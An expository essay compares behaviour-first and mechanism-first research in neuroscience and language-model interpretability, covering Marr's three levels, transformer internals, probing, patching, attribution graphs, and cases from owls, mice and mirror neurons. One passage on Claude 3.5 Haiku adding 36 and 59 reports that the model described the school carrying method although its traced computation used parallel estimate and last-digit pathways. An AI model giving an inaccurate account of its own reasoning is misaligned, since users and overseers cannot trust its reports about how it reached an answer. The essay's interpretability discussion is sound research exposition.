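# Behaviour-First and Mechanism-First Research in Neuroscience and AI Interpretability

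## The two orders of research and the terms they need

Behaviour-first and mechanism-first researchers study an animal or a computer program in opposite orders. A behaviour-first researcher might measure how accurately a barn owl turns its head towards a sound in the dark, then look for the neurons responsible. A mechanism-first researcher might record from neurons in the owl's brain, then ask what they are for. Both may end up describing the same auditory circuit. Neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone can understand the recordings without first studying the head turns.

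People who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, face the same choice. One researcher gives a model thousands of addition problems, finds out which ones it gets wrong, and then looks inside for what produces that pattern of errors. Another collects the numbers the model computes while it processes ordinary text, sorts them into recurring patterns, and asks what each pattern does. Research on the insides of neural networks is called interpretability, or mechanistic interpretability when it aims to reverse-engineer the computation. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues for putting behaviour first in neuroscience, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) applied much of its argument to artificial networks.

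### Behaviour and mechanism

Biologists do not agree on what behaviour is. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen defined it as "the total movements made by the intact animal". A later survey of working scientists led to a longer definition: the internally coordinated responses of whole organisms to stimuli, including inaction but excluding changes that are easier to understand as development. Krakauer and colleagues report both definitions and add that a response counts as behaviour only once someone has shown that it matters in the animal's natural life. Until then they call it a mere stimulus response, because almost anything done to an animal in a laboratory makes it respond. Rodents show behaviour in this sense when they run from a diving hawk but ignore a bird of similar size flying straight over.

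A language model has no natural habitat, so its behaviour is harder to define than an owl's. A behaviour can be defined broadly enough to cover both, as a regularity in how a whole animal or model responds to its situation, described without reference to its insides. This excludes a single strange answer from a chatbot, which is not a regularity, and the firing of a neuron, however regular, because a neuron is only a part.

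Krakauer and colleagues quote the philosopher William Bechtel's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function "in virtue of its component parts, component operations, and their organization". A complete list of parts therefore does not describe a mechanism, because it omits how the parts operate and are organised to produce a behaviour. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about artificial networks in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). One could in principle write out in full the mathematical function that a model computes, but the formula would not explain why the model gave a particular answer in a particular context.

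Bechtel's definition also ties every mechanism to something it does. Krakauer and colleagues take this as a reason to study behaviour first, since researchers have to describe what the parts do in terms drawn from the whole. The definition alone supports the weaker conclusion that a finished account of a mechanism has to mention what the mechanism produces. A researcher could still find the parts first and learn later what they produce.

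### Three senses of "first"

The word "first" covers three different claims in this dispute:

- Order of discovery: which finding came earlier.
- Priority for understanding: which finding people need in order to make sense of the other.
- Authority in conflict: which finding researchers should keep when the two disagree.

The finding that comes first in order of discovery may not be the one that has priority for understanding. Suppose a company uses a language model to book appointments. A researcher studying the model's internals finds a component that becomes active on some dates and not others, and she cannot tell what it is for. Months later, a tester notices that the model moves any appointment requested for a weekend to the following Monday. This explains the component, which is active on Saturdays and Sundays and makes the model more likely to answer "Monday". The internal finding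 came first, but the behavioural finding has priority for understanding because the component's purpose was unclear until someone noticed the appointments moving.

The company then retrains the model, which moves no appointments in a thousand test bookings. When the researcher looks inside again, the component is as active as ever, but a later component now cancels its effect. The tests suggest that the habit is gone, while the internals suggest that it is being suppressed. Which finding deserves more weight depends on the decision at hand, even though the order of discovery stays the same. The thousand tests are the better guide to next week's ordinary bookings. For judging whether an oddly worded request might bring the habit back, the surviving component is probably more informative than another thousand ordinary tests, though only an actual request that revives the habit would settle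 it.

The central claim of Krakauer and colleagues is that, where the goal is to explain a behaviour, behavioural research is "for the most part, epistemologically prior", meaning that it comes first in the order of understanding. They also advise neuroscientists, in most cases, to study the neural side after the behavioural work. Neither claim describes how discoveries have been made, so dates alone cannot settle whether they are right. One neural finding that happened to precede the behavioural one does not refute them, and a behaviour that somebody happened to notice first lends them little support unless the later internal work depended on it. For each case, one has to ask what the researchers could have made of one finding without the other.

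### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each possible token comes next. Tokens are words, fragments of words and special characters. Nearly all current models share a design called the transformer, and many interpretability researchers use the description of it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

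The model first turns each token into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a second part called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. The running total at a given position in the text is the residual stream. If $x_0$ is the starting vector for a token, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention part and the MLP add at layer $\ell$, then after $L$ layers the stream at that position is

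$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell).$$

The number of layers varies between models. GPT-3 has 96, and Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32. Gaperon's residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position. The layers pass information to one another only through this stream. Because each contribution is added to the stream, a researcher can remove one or insert another and observe the effect.

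Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that the head gives to position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from there and in what form it adds the copy to the stream at $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from is separate from what it copies. The MLP, by contrast, processes each position separately, using many artificial neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) attributes most of the extraction of text properties to the MLPs.

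In a model of this kind, a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, so only the last position has access to the whole input. The model predicts the next token from that position. A final step, unembedding, converts the stream there into a score $z_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities through $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

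The values in the matrices are called weights. In pretraining, the weights start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them over a vast body of text until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully and turns down dangerous requests. Both stages change the same weights, so a chatbot's habit may come from either. After training, the weights stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the model computes on a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next.

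### The tools of interpretability

The terms "feature" and "direction" come up with nearly every tool. A feature is a property of the input or planned output that the network represents internally, such as "this word is a verb". A direction is a vector in activation space, where moving further along the vector means more of a particular feature or tendency.

Most of the tools test for either correlation or causation. Millière and Buckner borrow their account of causation from the philosophy of science, in which one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed.

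A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations, for example whether a noun is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but this correlation does not show that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Probes also find only what the researcher thought to look for, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

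Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes, much as neurologists infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it. The causal evidence it gives is rough, because networks tend to spread one feature over many neurons and to use one neuron for many features, so ablating a few neurons disturbs more than the function under study.

Activation patching is more precise. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. She then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin". She runs the Germany sentence again, but replaces one component's activations with those stored from the France sentence. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carried information that caused the change. This is causal evidence only about the difference between the two sentences. Both should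 be completed with the name of a city, and the method does not reveal which components carry that shared fact, as Sharkey and colleagues note about a similar pair.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output, for instance to make its answers more polite. Steering is also an intervention, and it shows that the direction can produce the change. Ablation is a better test of whether the model normally relies on that direction.

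Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units. One method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, but this evidence is only correlational until an intervention supports it. The rewriting also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its training text. Autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on text in chat format had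 one.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which on one input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds it from a replacement model, in which features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder stand in for the MLPs. The method calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, then prunes weak contributions. On "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin. The arrows are causal within the replacement model but are only hypotheses about the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested this graph by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating California features in their place, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

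That is good evidence for the Dallas case, but the method does not do as well in general. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that excluded easy ones. The method also takes the attention weights $A_{ij}$ as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the attention head drew on the first word.

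In ablation, patching and steering, the researcher changes part of a model's computation and measures the effect. She can measure it on other features, but Lindsey et al. regard effects on the model's output as the most important check. Causal evidence about a mechanism therefore usually requires a behaviour chosen beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder can be run without one. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and according to Sharkey et al., the usual procedure for finding one begins with choosing a task that the model can already perform. He et al. nonetheless class mechanistic interpretability as a bottom-up approach that works from circuits to behaviour, a label that obscures how often the research starts from a chosen behaviour.

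## Marr's three levels of analysis

When He and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability "bottom-up", they assume a ranking of levels, which they take from the neuroscientist David Marr. In the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that understanding any system that processes information means answering three questions, each at a different level. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns what representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns what physical parts carry them out.

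### How Marr came to put the problem first

Marr began at the lowest level, with the wiring of neurons. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning skilled movements. He interpreted its regular wiring as a memory in which each of 15 million large neurons, called Purkinje cells, could learn to recognise more than 200 input patterns.

This kind of work was in favour at the time. Horace Barlow had found cells in the frog's retina that respond best to a small dark disc moving quickly to and fro. Frogs turn and snap at such a disc when they see it. Barlow concluded that describing how single nerve cells respond to and influence one another would be enough to explain what the nervous system does.

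By the early 1970s Marr had lost confidence in this programme. Researchers were no longer making discoveries as striking as those of the previous two decades. His own theory, even if correct, "did not much enlighten one about the motor system". It implied that a versatile mechanical arm would need a large, simple memory somewhere, but did not explain why or what to store in it. He judged other people's results by the same standard. Charles Gross and colleagues had found cells that respond to the sight of a hand, but this did not enable anyone to program a computer to detect hands.

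Marr moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, where people were trying to write programs that could see. Even finding the edges of objects in an image turned out to be hard. The work that impressed him most began with a precise problem: how to separate the effects of surface and illumination on the light that reaches the eye. Edwin Land and John McCann relied on the fact that illumination usually changes gradually across a scene, whereas surfaces often change sharply. Filtering out the gradual changes therefore leaves mostly the effects of the surfaces. Marr later doubted that human colour vision works this way, but he kept the style of explanation.

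Marr criticised both neurophysiology, which records from cells, and psychophysics, which measures how perception depends on the stimulus, for describing what cells or people do without explaining it. He wanted to start with an analysis of the problem rather than with neurons or behaviour, and he thought the best way to discover what is difficult about a task is to try to do it.

### The cash register

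Marr's main example is the cash register in a supermarket. At the computational level, what it does is add. Why it adds, and does not multiply, follows from what shoppers expect of a bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price unchanged.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference.
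- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr claimed that these rules define addition, but other operations also obey all four. One is $x \circ y = \sqrt[3]{x^3 + y^3}$, under which two £1 items would cost about £1.26. For prices in whole pence, addition is the only operation that also obeys a fifth rule, that a one-penny item always raises the bill by a penny. The gap is easy to fix here because everyone already knows what a till should do. A missing rule would be much harder to notice for a brain area whose task is unknown.

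At the algorithmic level, the register needs a way to represent numbers and a procedure for adding them. Most registers use decimal digits, start from the right and carry when a column exceeds 9. Binary or Roman numerals would also work, but each representation makes some information easier to see and other information harder to see. Powers of 10 are easy to recognize in decimal, for example, and powers of 2 in binary. The choice of representation also limits which procedures are practical, since multiplication, for instance, is hard to do in Roman numerals.

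The implementational level concerns the physical device that carries out the procedure. A child adding on paper may use the same procedure that the transistors in the till carry out, but in a different physical medium.

Marr thought the computational level mattered most. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone: "It just cannot be done." Feathers and wing shapes make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Similarly, the wiring of the retina can explain how a cell responds to a small round patch of light, but explaining why responding to a round patch is useful takes some mathematics of image filtering. Marr objected to studying neurons alone, but he still considered them relevant to vision. He traced some phenomena, such as the afterimage left by staring at a light bulb, mainly to the hardware.

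### Why the computational level is more than behaviour

Many readers of Marr have left the "why" out of his computational level. Some take a computational theory to state the phenomenon that needs explaining, and others take it to specify the mathematical function that the system computes. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that both readings leave out the environment. On their account, a computational theory also has to show why this function, and no other, suits the task in the world where the system operates.

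Their example is a network in the brainstem that helps to control eye movements. It receives signals that encode how fast the eye is to move, $v$, and produces signals that encode where the eye should be, $x$. It does this by integration, which means adding up velocity over time:

$$x(t) = x(0) + \int_0^t v(s)\,ds.$$

The equation describes what the network computes. It also describes a physical fact about eyes, since the position of anything that moves is the sum of its movements so far. This physical fact is the "why" of the computation, because a network that multiplied or factorised its inputs would point the eyes in the wrong direction.

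The example also shows that a computational theory need not be complete before researchers study the neurons. Electrical recordings had indicated that the network turns velocity signals into position signals, and theorists then used what they knew about moving eyes to infer that it integrates. Their theory therefore drew on both the recordings and an analysis of the task.

He et al. label the top level "computation/behavior". They include "why" questions in it, and they complain that interpretability researchers seldom ask what problem a network is solving or why. But most of the methods they list there observe or test behaviour. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, goes further and places behavioural tests as such at the computational level. One of his examples checks whether a model gives a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after a plural subject.

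Merging the computational level with behavioural description loses the standard by which a behaviour counts as success or failure. Suppose a till adds correctly up to £100 and then starts again from zero. A complete description of its behaviour includes both the correct sums and the reset, but gives no reason to treat them differently. The reset is a fault only in light of what a bill is for. Two well-known remarks about birds differ in the same way. Barlow wrote in 1961 that a wing would be mystifying to anyone who did not know that birds fly, a line that He and colleagues quote in support of starting at the top level. Barlow's remark appeals to a behaviour, whereas Marr asked for aerodynamics, which explains what flying requires.

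The merger also hides how much behaviour can reveal about the algorithm. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms, based on the same computational theory, for how the brain combines the images from the two eyes to judge depth. Different algorithms tend to fail differently when pushed to their limits, so experiments on human perception could distinguish between the two. They ruled out the first and supported the second. Marr accordingly tied psychophysics most closely to the algorithmic level. His case for putting the computational level first therefore does not by itself justify putting behavioural experiments first. He et al. cite Marr when they recommend starting from a list of behaviours, but they need a separate argument for that.

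### Can anyone study the levels separately?

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Patricia Churchland, a philosopher, and Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, objected that the levels constrain one another too much for anyone to study them independently. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and facts about neurons are among the best evidence for which one a brain uses.

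Marr's chapter gives some evidence for this. He noted that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer of his day had about as many connections as logic gates. Brains therefore suit algorithms that do many things at once. Someone who ignored this and looked for a long chain of separate steps would probably be looking for the wrong kind of algorithm.

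The child and the till illustrate that the same algorithm can run on different hardware. This is easy to confuse with the claim that a researcher can discover which algorithm a system uses without examining its hardware, which the example does not support. A decimal till and a binary till could print identical receipts, and opening them up might be the quickest way to tell them apart.

A common reply accepts that the levels constrain each other but still treats them as separate questions. Bechtel and Shagrir describe constraints in both directions. The information an organism gets from its environment limits which algorithms could work, and the available components rule out algorithms they cannot carry out. Knowing the algorithm can also lead researchers to look for structure in the environment that the algorithm exploits. He and colleagues adopt this view and use the term "mutual constraints".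 They credit the term to Vilas and colleagues (2024), who also recommended Marr's levels to interpretability researchers.

Separate questions are still useful because very different parts can be organised in the same way to do the same job. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a loop in which X inhibits Y and Y inhibits X. Biologists found this loop repeatedly in networks of genes. Simulations that did not specify what X and Y are showed that it can act as a switch, which needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only once the input has fallen much lower. Biologists need the diagram of the loop to explain this switching, but they have to identify the genes involved separately.

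This reply preserves the levels but weakens the case for any fixed order of research. If facts about components can rule out algorithms, and algorithms can help researchers notice overlooked features of the environment, then work can usefully begin at any level. Defenders of starting at the top argue that the algorithm of a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols is much easier to work out for someone who already knows that the calculator adds. Bechtel and Shagrir agree, but ask how that person found out that it adds. Marr's answer was to use clues from the environment, but they think he overestimated how often those clues are obvious.

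### The levels applied to language models

Part of the computational level seems to be known already for a language model, because its developers chose what to train it for. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) builds on this advantage. The table compares its version of the three levels with the cash register example.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model, after Ku and colleagues |
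|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why in this way? | Addition, because it fits what shoppers expect of a bill | Predicting the next token; comparison with an ideal solution |
| Algorithmic | By what representations and steps? | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Representations and processes inferred from errors, similarity judgements and word associations |
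| Implementational | In what physical parts? | Gears or transistors | Artificial neurons and circuits, studied with activation patching, sparse autoencoders and similar tools |

Their best example at the computational level comes from McCoy and colleagues, who used the training objective to predict behaviour. A model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is common text, even on tasks where that ought to make no difference. GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed this pattern. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When it decoded messages in a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for probable sentences and 13% for improbable strings of words. Newer models may do much better on both tasks, but the result still illustrates what the "why"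 can add, because a tester with no theory of the task would have had little reason to compare 29 with 30.

At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues also rely largely on behaviour. When researchers asked GPT-3 to rate how similar pairs of musical notes were, its ratings fell as the notes got further apart but rose again at an octave. A helix fits this pattern because pitch rises along it and notes an octave apart sit directly above one another. People's ratings follow the same pattern. This is indirect evidence about the model's representations, since a model could also have learned from text which notes people consider similar.

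The mapping has two weak points. The first is that the levels can describe either the learning process or the trained network. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that earlier work in machine learning had applied Marr's levels to the learning process, so that "the algorithm" meant the procedure that adjusts the weights. Describing that procedure does not explain which steps the trained network takes to answer a question. Similarly, the training objective explains the pressures that shaped a model, but two models trained on the same objective could still end up doing different things.

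The other difficulty is deciding where the implementational level begins. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. An artificial neuron is a piece of arithmetic, and the same model gives practically the same answers on different chips. By the standard of Marr's cash register example, only the chips are the implementation, and a circuit of artificial neurons is a detailed algorithm. Interpretability researchers who call such circuits the implementation use the word loosely, but usefully, for the finest description they have reason to study.

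### Adding 36 and 59

A single sum can illustrate all three levels. Given 36 + 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. At the computational level, the function is addition, as it is for a cash register, but the model adds for a different reason. Pretraining rewarded it for predicting text, and in most text the number after "36 + 59 =" is 95. In a transcript of a child's incorrect homework, some other number might be the better prediction, so addition suits the model's task only where the writer probably got the sum right.

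At the algorithmic level, Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how the model reached its answer, and found two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum. The other works out its last digit from the last digits of the two numbers, so that 6 and 9 give 5. Combining the two results gives the exact sum. If the estimate is 92, for example, the sum must be 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within 5 of the estimate. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so this works for any sum, provided that the estimate is off by less than 5.

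When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the units, carry the one, add the tens. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, and learned to produce the answers separately. Its explanation is also a behaviour, and anyone who read it as a description of the algorithm would have been misled.

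The model's mistakes might have given a better clue. Someone who forgets to carry the one gets 85, which is ten too small, and can make this mistake only on sums that involve carrying. A poor estimate combined with a correct last digit also gives an answer that is out by ten, but the answer can be too large or too small, and the error can occur on sums that involve no carrying, such as 32 + 54. Researchers could therefore tell the two methods apart from a large enough collection of mistakes, without looking inside the model. But a model that rarely gets two-digit sums wrong would give them few to study.

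The account is least detailed at the implementational level. The graph's features belong to the replacement model, so the graph identifies steps in the calculation more clearly than it identifies the original neurons that carry them out.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied addition in other models and described the algorithm differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they concluded that models combine many narrow heuristics. One neuron might respond when the answer falls in a certain range, another when a number fits a certain pattern, and each makes the answers that match its rule more likely. The correct answer becomes the most likely because it matches enough of these rules.

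Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers on a helix. A simplified version with a single period represents the number $a$ as

$$\left(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{10}\right).$$

The first entry gives the number's size, and the other two place its last digit on a circle. For example, 36 sits six tenths of the way round and 59 nine tenths. Adding the angles gives one full turn plus five tenths, which is the position for numbers ending in 5. Small networks trained only on modular addition can use a similar rotation.

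The helix separates size from last digit, much as Claude's two pathways do. It may also be compatible with the heuristics, since the helix finding mainly concerns how models represent numbers and the heuristics finding what they do with them. Davies and Khakzar recommend keeping these questions apart, which removes some of the apparent conflict here, since many narrow neurons could each read a different part of a helix. The remaining dispute is whether the model has one general procedure for addition. Both accounts already assume that the task is addition, so knowing the task cannot settle this, but the pattern of errors might. A collection of heuristics should fail on pairs of numbers that too few of the rules cover, whereas a rotation should work about equally well for every pair within its range.

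## The argument that behaviour must be studied first

Marr argued for analysing a problem before examining the parts that solve it. In 2017, Krakauer and colleagues went further and argued that neuroscientists should usually do behavioural work before neural work. By then, new tools let researchers switch chosen neurons on and off with light (optogenetics) and map every connection in a small nervous system (its connectome). Krakauer and colleagues suspected that these tools had led the field to replace a hard question, how a brain produces behaviour, with an easier one, what happens when somebody alters the brain. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, most psychologists probably found the message obvious, while neuroscientists immediately started arguing about it.

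The argument has four premises:

- Someone can describe a system, or change what it does, without understanding it.
- Many patterns of neural activity can produce the same behaviour, and one pattern can serve many behaviours.
- Some rules are visible only in the whole system.
- Researchers interpret neural results in concepts that come from the study of behaviour.

The conclusion that behavioural research is "for the most part, epistemologically prior" concerns its priority for understanding. It does not settle which finding to keep when a behavioural and a neural result conflict, and it does not apply to a biophysicist who only wants to know how a receptor opens. The paper's last sentence makes a stronger claim, without exceptions, that nobody can properly characterise the neural basis of a behaviour without first studying the behaviour in detail. The version with "for the most part" is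 much easier to defend because it allows exceptions.

### Does changing a behaviour explain it?

Krakauer and colleagues compare the brain to a game of chess. A child who cannot play because the pieces are too heavy can be given lighter ones, but nobody learns anything about chess from that fix. They think many neural experiments are like this. A researcher silences some neurons and a behaviour disappears, then activates them and it returns. She has learned that the neurons were necessary and sufficient for the behaviour in her experiment. She then writes that the circuit "mediates" the behaviour, which sounds like an explanation but only restates the result.

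"Neuroscience Needs Behavior" lists "filler verbs" that papers use to link neural circuits to behaviour, including "underlies", "regulates", "encodes", "generates", "plays a role in" and "is associated with". Grouping them is a little unfair, since "generates" makes a causal claim and "is associated with" does not. But none of these verbs gives the steps by which a circuit produces a behaviour, and a person could know all the necessary and sufficient conditions for a behaviour and still be unable to program a robot to perform it.

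The philosopher John Bickle holds that intervention does explain behaviour. *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism* (Bickle, De Sousa and Silva, 2022) sets out his view, which he calls ruthless reductionism and drew from the practice of molecular neuroscientists. These scientists alter a molecule in an animal's brain cells and track how the animal's behaviour changes. On Bickle's view, they have explained the behaviour once they have found the molecules responsible and the pathways that carry their effects to the muscles. Concepts such as circuits or information processing may help them find the molecules, but the explanation does not need those concepts.

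The experiment Bickle and his co-authors describe in most detail is about how mice link memories. Mice explored one box for ten minutes and a second box five hours later. Two days after that, they received a mild shock in the second box. When the researchers tested them, the mice froze for as long in the first box, where they had never been shocked, as in the second. Mice that had explored the boxes a week apart froze only in the second box. Neither group froze much in a third, unfamiliar box, so the shock had not simply made them afraid of boxes.

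Memories formed within hours of each other can therefore become linked, but those formed some days apart do not. The period for linking might end because a change in the neurons fades, or because another process actively ends it. The researchers found that the receptor CCR5 was highly active in memory-storing neurons from 6 to 24 hours after learning. When they activated CCR5 before the mice saw the second box, the mice did not link the two memories. When they reduced it, the mice linked boxes they had seen two or even seven days apart.

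This example supports Bickle. The interventions favoured an active process over a passive one, which watching ordinary mice had not settled, and it would be odd to deny that they improved our understanding of memory linking. But the researchers needed the behavioural finding to have a question to test, and they needed the third box to know that freezing was a sign of linked memories. The experiment suggests that interventions can add understanding as well as test causes, but that their meaning depends on behavioural work.

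Bickle and colleagues themselves accept that altering components one at a time can miss important parts of a system. In *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a paper on the search for the physical traces of memories, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) distinguish reductionist methods from reductionist explanations, which the dispute tends to conflate. They defend the methods, which intervene on cells and molecules, as indispensable for finding causes, but reject explanations that mention only cells and molecules as premature for memory. They also point out that experimental psychology and earlier research on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, gave the interventions a target. Their view seems right for the mouse experiments. *A matter of facts* (2005), an earlier reply to Bickle, went further by giving neither side priority and arguing that models of neurons and models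 of cognition should constrain each other.

### Many circuits and many behaviours

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the usual example of how little a list of an animal's parts can explain about its behaviour. Biologists know its genome, its cell types and every connection between its neurons, but they can only partly explain how these produce what the worm does. Krakauer and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that different circuits can produce the same behaviour and one circuit can take part in several behaviours. An intervention can therefore show that one circuit is sufficient for a behaviour without showing how many others would also be sufficient.

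Another difficulty is that an animal in an artificial laboratory task may produce neural activity that it never uses in its natural life. In a 2026 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 339*), Krakauer compared this to hammering in a nail with a phone. It can be done, but a person who studied only the hammering would learn little about phones.

The loose link between circuits and behaviour is also a problem for the behaviour-first side. If several circuits can produce one behaviour, even a perfect description of the behaviour does not identify the circuit that a given animal has. Neither kind of evidence is then enough alone, so choosing which to start with requires a separate reason. Krakauer and colleagues argue for starting with behaviour because brain tissue can do far more than an animal ever uses it for, and a researcher who knows the natural behaviour knows which activity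 is worth recording.

### Flocks of birds

A flock can turn as if it were one animal, although no bird is in charge. In 1987 Craig Reynolds reproduced this by giving simulated birds a few simple rules, such as "steer to average heading of neighbors". Krakauer and colleagues argue that nobody could have derived such a rule by dissecting a bird, and that one has to watch the flock, guess at rules and run the simulation. They extend the argument to the brain by analogy, with neurons in place of the birds and an arm reaching for a cup in place of the flock.

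They aim the example partly at researchers who agree that single neurons are too small a unit and want to record from whole circuits. One such researcher, in *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners*, compared studying single neurons to watching television one pixel at a time. Krakauer replied that moving to circuits swaps "neuron" for "neural circuit" and repeats the mistake. Even with a recording of every neuron involved in a reach, someone would still have to say what a reach is and what problems it poses.

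Flocking supports a narrower claim than the one drawn from it. Studying a bird in isolation would not reveal the rule, but the rule describes what each bird does, so closely studying one bird among its neighbours would be useful. A simulation that flocks also shows only that its rules are sufficient. Other rules might produce a similar flock, and finding out which ones real birds follow could require tracking individuals or testing which neighbours a bird can see.

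### Mirror neurons

In 1992 di Pellegrino and colleagues described cells in the premotor cortex of monkeys, an area that helps prepare movements. The cells fired both when a monkey performed an action with a particular goal and when it watched someone else perform that action. The same laboratory later named them mirror neurons, and many researchers came to believe that they enable a monkey to understand what others are doing. These researchers reasoned that the cells carry information about the monkey's own intention when it acts, so if the same cells fire when it watches, the monkey must understand the other's intention.

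Krakauer and colleagues object that most of this research never tested whether the monkey understood anything. The experimenters used behaviour to make the neurons fire, then interpreted the firing as understanding. Saying that the neurons themselves understand is worse, because understanding is something a whole animal does. Philosophers call this the mereological fallacy, the mistake of attributing to a part what belongs to the whole. They add, citing a 2009 review by Gregory Hickok, that studies of how well patients understand actions do not support the mirror-neuron account.

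The account's defenders include Giacomo Rizzolatti, one of the discoverers of mirror neurons. They point to experiments in which some of the cells fired even when a screen hid the end of a grasping movement, as long as the monkey knew there was an object behind the screen. A cell that responded only to the sight of a hand closing on food should not have fired. Defenders also use "understanding" to mean only that the monkey recognises the goal of an action by matching it to one it can perform itself.

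The screen experiments make a simple visual explanation less likely, but they are still recordings. The missing evidence would come from a monkey that had to choose between two boxes according to what another monkey was reaching for, and that chose badly when its mirror neurons were silent. This test could come after the recordings, and nobody would have thought of it without them. The episode therefore illustrates the priority of behaviour for understanding, because the claim that mirror neurons explain understanding needed behavioural evidence, but it does not show that behavioural work must come earlier in time.

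Krakauer said in The Jim Rutt Show interview that mirror neurons had since gone out of favour. A friend at a cognitive science journal had told him that they were once the subject of a third to a half of all submissions. He now worries more about the word "representation", which researchers use both for what a person has in mind and for what neurons do, so a psychological idea enters the description of neural data without anyone testing it.

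### How owls and gerbils locate a sound

The barn owl is the best of the four cases that Krakauer and colleagues offer in support of their view. An owl hunting in the dark has to work out how far to the left or right a sound is. One clue is the interaural time difference, the delay between the sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. If the ears are a distance $d$ apart, sound travels at speed $c$, and the source is at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the difference is roughly

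$$\Delta t = \frac{d \sin\theta}{c}.$$

If two ears are 5 cm apart and sound travels at 343 metres per second, sound from a source straight ahead reaches both ears at the same time. Sound from a source 30° to the right reaches the right ear first, by $0.05 \times 0.5 / 343$ seconds, or about 73 microseconds (millionths of a second). The largest possible delay, for a source directly to one side, is about 146 microseconds.

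In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for a nervous system to measure such tiny intervals. Each ear sends signals along fibres, called delay lines, that delay them by different amounts. The fibres meet at a row of cells, called coincidence detectors, which respond most strongly when signals from both ears arrive together. With the sound 30° to the right, the right ear's signal starts 73 microseconds before the left's, so the cell that responds most is the one whose right-ear fibre delays the signal by 73 microseconds more than its left-ear fibre.

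| Extra delay on the right-ear fibre (microseconds) | Gap between the two arrivals, sound at 30° right (microseconds) | Sound direction that excites the cell most |
|---|---|---|
| −146 | 219 | 90° left |
| −73 | 146 | 30° left |
| 0 | 73 | Straight ahead |
| 73 | 0 | 30° right |
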